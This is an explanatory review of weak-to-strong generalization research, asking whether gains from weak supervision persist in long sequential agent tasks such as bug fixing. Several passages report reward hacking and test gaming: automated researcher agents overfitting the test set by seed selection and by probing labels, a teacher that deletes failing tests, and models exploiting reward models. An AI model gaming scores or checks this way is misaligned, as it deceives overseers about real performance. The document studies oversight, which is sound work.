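# Do gains from weak supervision on classification survive in long-horizon sequential tasks?

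## From single predictions to sequences of actions

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model (the strong student) learns from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak teacher) and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Researchers study this mainly as a stand-in for human oversight, since people may have to train AI systems on tasks that the systems already do better than people. If a strong student reliably avoids repeating its teacher's mistakes, flawed human supervision may be good enough.

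Most of the evidence comes from single predictions, where the student classifies a text or picks the better of two answers, and a mistake on one item doesn't affect the next. But much of the work that people now give to AI systems requires a sequence of actions. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a command line, may take a hundred actions to finish one job, and a mistake at the tenth changes the situation it faces at the eleventh. Whether the student keeps its advantage in such tasks is disputed. One view is that the gains carry over, another is that they fade as tasks get longer, and a third is that they fade only until the teacher starts correcting the student in situations the student's own actions lead to.

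### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) gave the problem its present form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family that had no further training for any particular task. The models' pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, so weak teachers could be paired with much stronger students.

For each task they ran three trainings. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, errors included. That model is the weak teacher. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the weak labels, which made it the strong student. Finally they fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels, and its score is the ceiling, the performance that the student reaches with correct supervision. The three test scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

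PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

PGR was almost always positive, but its size depended heavily on the task. The most favorable results came from 22 language datasets, covering areas such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, that were converted to binary classification. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the student was trained with many orders of magnitude more compute than the teacher, and often more than 50% for the largest students. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. Burns and colleagues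 raised that to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label.

In the chess puzzles, the model sees a position and has to name the best move. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the language results. Training through intermediate model sizes helped. In this method, the teacher's labels train a slightly larger model, which then labels the data for the next size up, and so on to the largest.

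The poorest results came from reward modelling, the task of predicting which reply to a chatbot user human raters preferred. Developers use a reward model to score a chatbot's answers while training the chatbot by reinforcement learning. On this task, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the models on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised that share by 10 to 20 percentage points. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the confidence term did not work on this data.

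The usual explanation for these gains is that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has, but the gains were measured on single predictions. Even in chess, where each puzzle in the dataset comes with a sequence of optimal moves, Burns and colleagues scored only the first move, so no student had to play on from a position that its own bad move had created. For reward models, they measured only how often the model picked the preferred reply. They did not study the reinforcement learning that would normally follow, in which a chatbot optimizes against the reward model's errors. Their paper leaves "complicated generative tasks" to future work.

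### Single predictions in 2026

Researchers have since closed most of the gap that the 2023 work left open on single predictions, at least with small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel to maximize PGR. These agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. All the tasks were two-way classifications: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days and cost roughly $18,000.

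The 0.97 needs some discounting because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set effectively became a validation set used for tuning. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out individual test labels by flipping one answer and checking whether the score changed.

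New datasets are a better test, and the results on them were mixed. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method relying heavily on the student's predictions before any training, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

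They also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about chat helpfulness. The method had scored 0.78 on the original chat data, which was below the record. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines this with the untrained student's preference, and trains the student on the revised labels. The best configuration gained half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct any labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B. Automated researchers later had more success on a large model when Anthropic assigned them to repair alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but that is a different task, which PGR does not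 measure.

A less automated method gives similar results. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each weak label is correct, then kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. Training this network requires some correct labels, which can come from a related dataset. On multiple-choice questions, a 14-billion-parameter student with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher scored 87.1% after training on the filtered labels, against 87.0% after training on correct ones. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 26.6%, against 27.4% with correct labels, although its teacher solved under 5% of the problems. Chess results were more mixed: students from the Qwen family often did better with filtered labels than with the dataset's own, but the largest OLMo 2 student scored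 41.5%, against 54.5% with correct labels. As in 2023, a chess answer counted as correct if it matched the best move in a single position.

The multiple-choice figures also show a weakness in PGR. The teacher scored 52.6%, so a student trained on unfiltered weak labels, at 86.0%, has a PGR of 0.97. But the student already scored 79.4% before it had seen any weak labels, which is a PGR of 0.78. Most of the gap that PGR counts as recovered was therefore already closed before weak training began. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring recovery from the untrained student's score, so their percentages are not PGR and are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues. Similarly, when a student agent beats its teacher at a long task, the teacher's supervision may account for little of the lead.

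### An agent fixing a bug

The vocabulary for sequential tasks comes from imitation learning, and one example can illustrate all of it. An agent receives a software project and a bug report. It searches the project for the faulty file, reads it, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits again, and submits a patch. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies agents of this kind, whose attempts can run to 80 turns.

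At each turn the agent is in some state. For a language model, the state includes both the current contents of the project and the history of the attempt, because the model takes as input every command it has issued, every output it got back, and its own written reasoning. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each possible action a in each state s. In practice the policy is the model itself. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on to the end. The horizon, H, is the number of dependent steps in the task.

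Horizons of 50 or 200 steps are common. In one attempt that Lauffer and colleagues reproduce, the agent spent its first 29 turns looking for the bug without finding it. Rebuilding a whole program from its documentation and a working copy takes longer. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 260 model calls per task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475, while GPT 5.4 stopped after 16 on the same tasks. The horizon therefore depends partly on the agent, so a teacher and a student given the same bug may face different values of H.

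The simplest way to train a student on such work is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded trajectories of the teacher fixing many bugs. Each step is one labelled example, with the history sₜ as the input and the teacher's action aₜ as the label. Training maximizes the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ), the log probability that the student gives to the teacher's action, over all recorded steps. So far, the bug-fixing student learns in the same way as the students of 2023, from many separate predictions, some of them wrong.

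A sentiment classifier's answers don't affect which test sentences it sees next, but the bug-fixing student's actions change the states it has to work in. If it edits the wrong file at turn 6, then from turn 7 on it works in a project with two faults and reads error messages that its teacher never caused and so never showed it how to handle. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the student meets when it acts is called covariate shift. It can make errors compound, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the square of the horizon.

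Lauffer and colleagues measured the shift directly in two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained by behaviour cloning on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students and the teacher each attempted ten bugs fifty times. The researchers converted the history at every turn into a vector and computed the distance between the student's set of vectors and the teacher's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly, whereas random subsets of the teacher's own attempts stayed close to one another throughout. The shift therefore grows along the trajectory even in students trained to imitate the teacher. But the teacher here was the stronger model. When the student is stronger, the same distance might mean that the student has gone wrong, or that it has found the right file sooner than its teacher would have.

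### What it means for the gain to survive

The question of whether weak-to-strong gains survive long tasks can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions. In the weakest sense, the gain survives if the student still completes more tasks than its teacher. In a proportional sense, it survives if the ratio of their success rates stays the same; for example, a student that succeeds twice as often as its teacher on short tasks also does so on long ones. In the sense used in the 2023 experiments, it survives if PGR stays the same, meaning that the student still closes the same fraction of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own ceiling.

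An agent's accuracy on single steps and its chance of finishing a task can differ widely, as a simple model shows. In this model, the bug-fixing agent succeeds only if all H of its steps are right, and each step is right with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finishing the task is then pᴴ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents this model and states its two assumptions, that step accuracy is constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake.

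Suppose the weak teacher has a per-step accuracy of 0.95, the strong student 0.97 and the ceiling 0.99. On single steps, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

| Steps (H) | Teacher succeeds | Student succeeds | Ceiling succeeds | Student ÷ teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.737 | 0.904 | 1.23 | 0.45 |
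| 50 | 0.077 | 0.218 | 0.605 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.0023 | 0.134 | 64 | 0.02 |

The student beats its teacher at every length. Its success rate is about 1.02 times the teacher's on a single step and about 64 times the teacher's over 200 steps, while PGR falls from a half to almost zero. These figures assume no covariate shift, so the student's accuracy is 0.97 at every step, whatever state it is in.

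As the task gets longer, the student's success rate rises relative to its teacher's, but its PGR falls. The ratio of the student's success rate to the teacher's is (0.97/0.95)ᴴ, which grows by about 2% with each step. On a long task, the teacher's success rate is negligible, so PGR is close to the ratio of the student's success rate to the ceiling's, (0.97/0.99)ᴴ, which shrinks by about 2% with each step. The PGR of any student that falls short of its ceiling by a constant margin per step will approach zero if the task is long enough. To keep a PGR of 0.5 at 50 steps, the student in the example would need a per-step accuracy of about 0.979, which is a per-step PGR of 0.72. At 200 steps, it would need an accuracy of about 0.987, a per-step PGR of 0.91.

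Neither measure suits every purpose. In 100,000 attempts at the 200-step task, the teacher would succeed about 4 times, the student 226 times and the ceiling model about 13,400 times. A 64-fold improvement over the teacher helps little if someone needs the bug fixed, and PGR reflects that. The factor would also be nearly impossible to measure, because on a benchmark of 500 such tasks the teacher would most likely solve none and the student one. The difference between their success rates grows to 19 percentage points at about 25 steps, then shrinks because both fail increasingly often.

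So a PGR that falls as tasks get longer is evidence that weak supervision breaks down in sequential work only if it falls more steeply than independent errors would make it fall. One way to check is to compute PGR on the logarithms of the success rates. If errors are independent and nothing else changes, the result is the same at every task length (0.51 in the example). Another is to compare the task length that each model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues derive this length as ln(0.5)/ln(p), which gives about 14 steps for the teacher, 23 for the student and 69 for the ceiling. The student's length is 1.7 times the teacher's, and the ratio is the same if the threshold is 80% success instead of 50%.

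According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long-horizon agents, measured success rates can be higher or lower than the simple exponential model predicts. Sinha and colleagues found one reason for faster decay. They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a dictionary, a task that requires no planning, and inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors the history contained, the more the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start.

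*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths and likewise argues that errors cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. The effect of length varied greatly with the kind of work. On software tasks, the average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 for jobs that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Longer software jobs are also more intricate, so it is hard to say how much of the decline on software tasks is due to length itself.

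The assumption that agents never repair a mistake is the least realistic one for bug fixing. Tests are meant to reveal mistakes, and the software that connects a model to its tools can reveal more. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a version of this software that reports every failed command to the model so it can respond, and checks each Python file for errors as soon as it is edited. Repairing mistakes raises PGR. If the teacher, student and ceiling model all caught and undid half of their wrong steps without taking extra steps, their effective accuracies would be 0.975, 0.985 and 0.995, and PGR at 50 steps would be 0.38 instead of 0.27.

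## The view that the gains carry over

People who expect weak-to-strong gains to survive in long tasks rely on two claims. The first is that the student mostly learns from weak labels which task to do, then uses its own knowledge, which is available at every step. The second is that imitation does not have to get worse as tasks get longer. Both claims have mathematical support, but the proofs use different assumptions, and it is hard to get both to hold for the same student.

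### Weak labels as a pointer to a known task

Burns and colleagues explained the first claim with an example about code. A model that can write complicated programs probably also has some grasp of whether a program does what the user asked. Its supervisor therefore doesn't have to teach it programming, only to convey that it should follow the user's request, and labels that are sometimes wrong can still be enough for that. Researchers call this elicitation because the training draws out an existing ability instead of creating one. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes the same idea as salience, meaning that some tasks stand out to the student before it sees any labels. The multiple-choice results of Uzunoğlu and colleagues fit this account, since their student was close to its ceiling before any weak training.

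The weak teacher's trajectories for the bug-fixing agent may contain clumsy searches and wrong edits, but they all show the same task of finding the fault, fixing it and running the tests. If the student learns only the task from them, as elicitation implies, it doesn't need a label for every state. When it meets an error message that isn't in those trajectories, it can use what it learned about error messages in pretraining. Covariate shift would then do much less harm than it does to a student that relies only on the trajectories.

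Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, put this idea into a formula. They treat a language model as a mixture of many possible behaviours, which they call latent concepts and number with k:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₖ p(answer | question, k) · p(k | prompt)

The first factor is how well the model answers once a concept is fixed, and the second is the weight it gives to each concept. Weak labels only need to change these concept weights. In one example, the concept is talking like a pirate. Falcon 7B, a small model, was told to answer as a pirate. It got the style right but named the wrong actor when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 was then asked the same question, with other pirate answers from Falcon in its prompt. It answered in the same style and correctly named Paul Newman.

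Fine-tuning on the weak answers worked less well. The original GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but after fine-tuning on Falcon's answers it replied in pirate talk and listed none. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, a fine-tuned student ends up somewhere between the original student and the teacher. If the teacher errs in a consistent direction, some error remains however many weak labels the student gets. If the teacher's errors are only random noise around the right answer, the student can still learn that answer, though it needs more data than with correct labels. Their remedy is to have the original strong model rewrite the weak labels, using a few of them as examples in its prompt, and to train the student on the rewritten labels.

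Longer training can also undo the gain. A student can lower its training loss by learning its supervisor's errors along with the task. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues saw this in some cases, where accuracy on the correct labels began to fall before training ended.

The formula also suggests a risk specific to long tasks. The weights on the concepts depend on the whole prompt, which for an agent includes the history of its own attempt. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when the history already contained errors. This may be because a history full of mistakes shifts the weights toward careless work, in which case the student would have the right knowledge at step 100 but be less likely to use it.

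### How much the student gains

Elicitation explains why a student might beat its teacher but not by how much. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a lower limit on the gain for tasks where the answer is a number. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between the predictions of two models f and g. Their bound is:

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

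The last term, the misfit, measures how far the trained student's predictions are from the weak labels. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.20, the student's error is at most 0.10.

The bound requires the training loss to be squared error and the functions the student can learn to form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. The set must also contain the correct function, but the bound places no restrictions on the teacher's function.

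The proof is geometric. Each function is a point in space, and d is the squared distance between points. Training moves the student to the point in its set closest to the teacher. The truth is also in this set. If the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth had an angle of less than 90 degrees at the student, a small step from the student toward the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. Because the set is convex, that step would stay inside it, so the student would not have been at the closest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges to give the bound.

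A small example shows which errors disappear. Suppose the correct answer is 5 for each of three inputs, the teacher answers 4, 5 and 9, and the student can learn only a single constant. The student learns the teacher's average, 6. The teacher's mean squared error is 5.67, the misfit between student and teacher is 4.67, and the student's error is the difference, 1.00. The student doesn't reproduce the scatter in the teacher's answers because a constant can't represent it, but it still answers one too high, as the teacher does on average.

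Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version for a student that can only approximate the truth and has a limited number of weak labels. The extra error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving that error takes sixteen times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic data, the measured gain closely matched the misfit. They also tested the result on molecular prediction and language tasks.

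The bound doesn't transfer directly to an agent, which chooses among discrete actions and is usually trained on log probabilities instead of squared error. The bound also averages over the inputs in the training data. For a student that learns from recorded trajectories, those inputs are the states its teacher reached, so the bound gives no guarantee for states that only the student reaches.

### Similar inputs share answers

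A different explanation of the gain does cover inputs that the teacher didn't label. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two effects in classification. The student can get inputs right that its teacher labelled wrongly, which the paper calls pseudolabel correction, or inputs that its teacher didn't label, which it calls coverage expansion. Both effects depend on similar inputs having the same answer.

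Their teacher was a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. Suppose a critic writes that it is incredible how dull a film is. The rule wrongly labels this review positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase with "horrible" in place of "incredible" negative. A student that treats the two reviews alike can't fit both labels. If most paraphrases of this kind are labeled correctly, the student fits the labels best by calling all versions negative, which corrects the teacher's mistake.

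The theory calls an input's close relatives, such as its paraphrases, its neighbourhood. The correction theorem requires a property called expansion, with a strength c. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled inputs that the student gets right. The neighbours of this group must make up a share of the mislabelled inputs that is at least c times the group's share of the correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.85 and the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, at least 76% of the mislabelled reviews have a neighbour among them. A student that gives neighbours the same answer will be right on those as well. Leaving aside inputs where the student treats neighbours differently, the bound is:

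student's error ≤ misfit + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate, and misfit is the share of the teacher's labels that the student contradicts. Misfit counts against the student in this bound, whereas Charikar and colleagues subtract it because they consider only a student that has fitted the weak labels as closely as it can. Any remaining misfit is then teacher error that the student could not copy. The bound from Lang and colleagues also applies to students that disagree with their teacher for no good reason.

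Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews with a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors. On negative reviews, the teacher's error rate was 0.11 and the student's was 0.04. On positive reviews the student made no gain, with an error rate of 0.35 against the teacher's 0.33. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and the theory predicted correction only for the negative reviews. On reviews that the rule left unlabelled, the student's error rates were 0.16 and 0.29, well below the 0.50 of random guessing. These are the worst results of five training runs. The student's representation also matters, because a classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and then it gains nothing.

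A student needs coverage expansion in long tasks because the states that its teacher never reached are unlabelled inputs. If an unfamiliar error message resembles one that the teacher handled correctly, the student can respond in the same way. But this requires unfamiliar states to resemble familiar ones, and Lauffer and colleagues found that students moved further from their teacher's states for most of the attempt. It also requires similar states to call for the same action, which they do less reliably in software than in film reviews, because a single changed character can turn a correct line of code into the bug that the agent is looking for.

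A student can outperform its teacher even when it is able to copy the teacher exactly, although both explanations might suggest otherwise. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove this in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* for a simplified model with linear classifiers and normally distributed inputs. Their student fits every weak label in its training data, and those labels are barely better than coin flips. With too few labels, the student's accuracy on new inputs is also near chance, but above a threshold number of labels it approaches 100% as the problem grows. In some versions of the model, the same student would remain near chance if it trained only on the smaller set of correct labels used to train the teacher.

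This works because the student's features emphasize the direction in the data that determines the correct answer. The weak labels contain a slight signal in that direction, which accumulates over many examples, while the teacher's errors are spread over very many other directions and have little effect on any new prediction. Wu and Sahai note that their result conflicts with the claim by Somerstep and colleagues that plain fine-tuning on weak labels tends to fail. The two models assume different kinds of teacher error. In Wu and Sahai's model, more labels help the student average the errors away, whereas Somerstep and colleagues assume a biased teacher that repeats the same error in every label.

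### Imitation that does not degrade with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under conditions common in practice, behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth in loss with task length that older theory predicted.

They compare a student with the teacher whose trajectories it imitates. Each attempt earns a total reward between 0 and R. If the only reward is 1 for a fixed bug, R is 1 however many steps the attempt takes. The student's regret is the teacher's average total reward minus its own. The student trains on n recorded trajectories and chooses from a class of N possible policies, one of which is the teacher's own, so the problem is realizable. For a deterministic teacher, which always takes the same action in the same state, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

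regret ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

The bound doesn't depend on the horizon H. With a million policies, a thousand trajectories, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the student's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below its teacher's, whether the task takes 10 steps or 500. The older analysis multiplies the regret by H, so with the same data its guarantee would be worthless at 50 steps.

The proof starts from the usual training objective, the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ), whose negative is called the logarithmic loss. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes the sum also makes the recorded trajectories most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation with whole trajectories as the data points, and standard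 results limit how far the student's distribution over trajectories can be from the teacher's. The limit depends on the number of trajectories and the size of the policy class, but not on the number of steps.

The rest of the proof deals with covariate shift. If the student and its teacher start from the same state and chance events in the environment turn out the same way for both, they pass through the same states until they first choose different actions. The probability of at least one disagreement during an attempt is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and data from the teacher's attempts is enough to keep it small. Covariate shift begins only after the first disagreement, and the student can then lose at most R, because no attempt earns more than R. So the regret is at most R times the probability of any disagreement.

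This is consistent with the earlier example of independent errors, in which a fixed error rate per step ruins long attempts, because the theorem doesn't fix the error rate per step. If disagreements occur independently and the total per attempt stays the same, the rate per step must fall in proportion to 1/H. A trajectory of 500 steps contains ten times as many examples as one of 50, and a student that uses the same parameters at every step can learn from all of them. A student with separate parameters for each step can't pool its examples, so length hurts it more. The table shows how regret grows in each case for deterministic teachers, leaving out constants. M is the number of possible rules for a single step.

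| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (total at most R, whatever the length) | R · log N / n | H · R · log M / n |
| Dense (up to 1 at every step, so R = H) | H · log N / n | H² · log M / n |

Language models belong in the first column because they apply the same network at every step, and bug fixing has a sparse reward, which puts this case in the most favourable cell of the table. The quadratic growth of the older theory appears only in the opposite corner. Foster and colleagues point out that ordinary language-model training is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, where each action is a token (a word or piece of a word). They suspect that when errors pile up in long generated texts, the cause is imperfect learning, for example from the architecture or the optimization, rather than a basic flaw of next-token prediction.

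The guarantee is weaker for teachers that choose actions with some randomness, as language models usually do. With sparse rewards, the regret still doesn't depend on H, but it shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. With dense rewards, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with H², even when the student uses the same parameters at every step.

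The bound's numbers shouldn't be taken literally for large models either. Counting every possible setting of 7 billion 16-bit weights gives a log N of about 78 billion, and the bound would then require more trajectories than anyone could record. Fine-tuning a pretrained model surely explores far fewer policies, but nobody can say how many. The theorem establishes how regret changes with length when the difficulty of the learning problem stays the same.

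Foster and colleagues tested this prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two simulated tasks. In Walker2d, a stick figure learns to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. The teachers were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each student started from new random weights but had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher exactly. The researchers also scaled the rewards to keep the total in the same range at every horizon. Regret hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d and fell somewhat in Beamrider, probably because longer attempts supplied more training examples. Training with squared error instead of the logarithmic loss gave similar results in Walker2d, so the experiments are better evidence that regret can stay flat than that the logarithmic loss keeps it flat.

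Regret did rise with length in a third task, where a small transformer had to close the open brackets in a string in the right order, and it rose slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's behaviour becoming harder to learn as the horizon grew. A measure of the teacher network's complexity, based on the size of its weights, increased strongly with length in the bracket task but only a little in the driving game. Closing a longer string of brackets requires keeping track of more of them, whereas walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50. Longer software jobs also tend to be more intricate, so software work probably resembles the bracket task more than walking.

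The same theory gives reason to doubt that long tasks need interactive correction. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two possible policies, in which every imitation method has a regret of at least a constant times H/n when rewards are dense. This bound holds even for methods that let the student act and then ask the teacher what it would have done in each state, and even when mistakes are easy to recover from. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate if the student uses the same parameters at every step, so no interactive method can improve on its dependence on length for all policy classes, though one may do better on particular classes. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that their main theorem leaves out, such as students that can't represent their teacher exactly.

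### Matching the teacher and beating it

The main problem with applying this theorem to weak supervision is that it compares the student with its teacher. Foster and colleagues call the teacher an expert but don't assume that it acts well, so their result also applies to a weak teacher. In that case, it guarantees only that the student will be nearly as good as a poor model. This rules out a collapse in long tasks but doesn't establish any gain that could carry over.

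A student that rarely departs from its teacher's choices also can't do much better than its teacher. In the earlier example, the student led its teacher by 14 percentage points on 50-step tasks. To beat a deterministic teacher by that much, a student has to depart from the teacher's choices in at least 14% of its attempts. By the theorem, the rate of departure approaches zero as the number of trajectories grows, so the student's lead shrinks along with its regret.

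A supporter of the carry-over view can answer that the student should be compared with the ceiling model, not the teacher. Limiting disagreement with any deterministic policy also limits regret relative to it, whether or not that policy produced the training data. If a weakly trained student gets through nearly all attempts without departing from the ceiling model's choices, its success rate will be close to the ceiling at any task length. It will stay within 10 percentage points if the student departs at least once in no more than 10% of attempts. If departures are independent, that allows a departure on about 1% of steps in a 10-step task but only about 0.05% in a 200-step task.

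The results on weak labels limit the average error on single predictions, so they don't show that students become this reliable. Converting error per step into error per attempt brings back the factor of H. For PGR to hold up as tasks get longer, the student would have to make fewer errors per step relative to its ceiling, just as it disagrees with its teacher less often per step in the theorem of Foster and colleagues. In that theorem, the longer trajectories provide the extra examples that make this possible.

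Whether extra weak labels have the same effect depends on the teacher's mistakes. More labels help the student average out scattered mistakes, as in the model of Wu and Sahai, but not consistent ones. In the example with three inputs, a million more answers with the same pattern would still leave the student exactly one too high. A weak teacher that often edits the wrong file, but a different one each time, may do its student little harm. A teacher that habitually deletes failing tests instead of fixing the code does so in every trajectory, and more often in longer ones, so the student has to rely on what it already knew to reject the habit. The case for carry-over is therefore strongest when the student already understands the task well and its teacher's errors have little in common.

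### A few expensive long examples

Even if weak labels alone are not enough for long tasks, a small amount of good supervision may make up the difference. A participant in an online forum made this argument about training chatbots with human feedback on inputs of more than a million tokens, which are too long for people to read routinely. The participant suggested that a model trained extensively on short inputs might need only a few thousand examples with long ones. A developer with $2 million could spend $2,000 on each of 1,000 examples, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. A hundred skilled employees, each spending five days per example, could finish all 1,000 in 50 days.

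The same participant proposed combining these examples with hundreds of thousands of weak labels. One part of the reward model would learn to predict the weak labels, and another would learn the difference between the weak label and the careful one. This would address the teacher's consistent mistakes, which should be easy to learn from a few corrections. Any gains on long tasks would then come partly from careful human work, which would supply the accuracy that the weak labels lacked.

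The participant said the figures were plausible guesses and knew of no interesting experiments on how many examples such a transfer takes. Another participant, who had worked on early human-feedback training for Google's Gemini models, reported that larger models exploited the reward model more, so the developers had to keep collecting new preferences and retraining it. The first replied that this problem is somewhat separate from poor generalization, because reinforcement learning selects for answers that exploit the reward model. A bug-fixing agent could have both problems, since it may reach unfamiliar states late in an attempt and its training may reward it for finding its supervisor's blind spots.

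## The view that the gains fade with length

The argument that gains fade depends on what happens after the student first does something its teacher would not have done. Foster and colleagues could treat everything after that point as a failure, because in their theorem such departures become rare as the training data grows. But a student that beats its teacher has to depart from it fairly often. If it then tends to make mistakes in the unfamiliar states that follow, its advantage on single steps can disappear over a long task, and it may even do worse than its teacher.

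### How one mistake can cost the rest of an attempt

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the argument its classical form. Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and the student chooses differently in a fraction e of the states that the teacher visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, so an attempt of H steps costs at most H. Their bound is:

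student's total cost ≤ teacher's total cost + e·H²

As in the proof by Foster and colleagues, the student and teacher pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance of disagreement averages e per step, so the chance of at least one disagreement in the whole attempt is at most e·H. An attempt with a disagreement can score at most H worse than the teacher's would have. Multiplying the two bounds gives e·H². One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first disagreement can occur, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

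Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the loss step by step. If the student errs with probability e at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never gets back on track, it loses that step and all later ones, which is H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore:

Σₜ e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ · (H − t + 1)

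With an error rate of 1%, this comes to about half a step in a 10-step task and 37 steps in a 100-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large.

| Steps (H) | Steps lost if a mistake costs only itself | Steps lost if the first mistake costs all that remain | Upper bound (e·H², at most H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
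| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

At 100 steps, the bound e·H² equals the length of the task. For longer tasks, it exceeds the number of steps that can be lost, so the loss can't keep growing quadratically. The loss then grows roughly in proportion to the task's length, because the student is off track for most of it.

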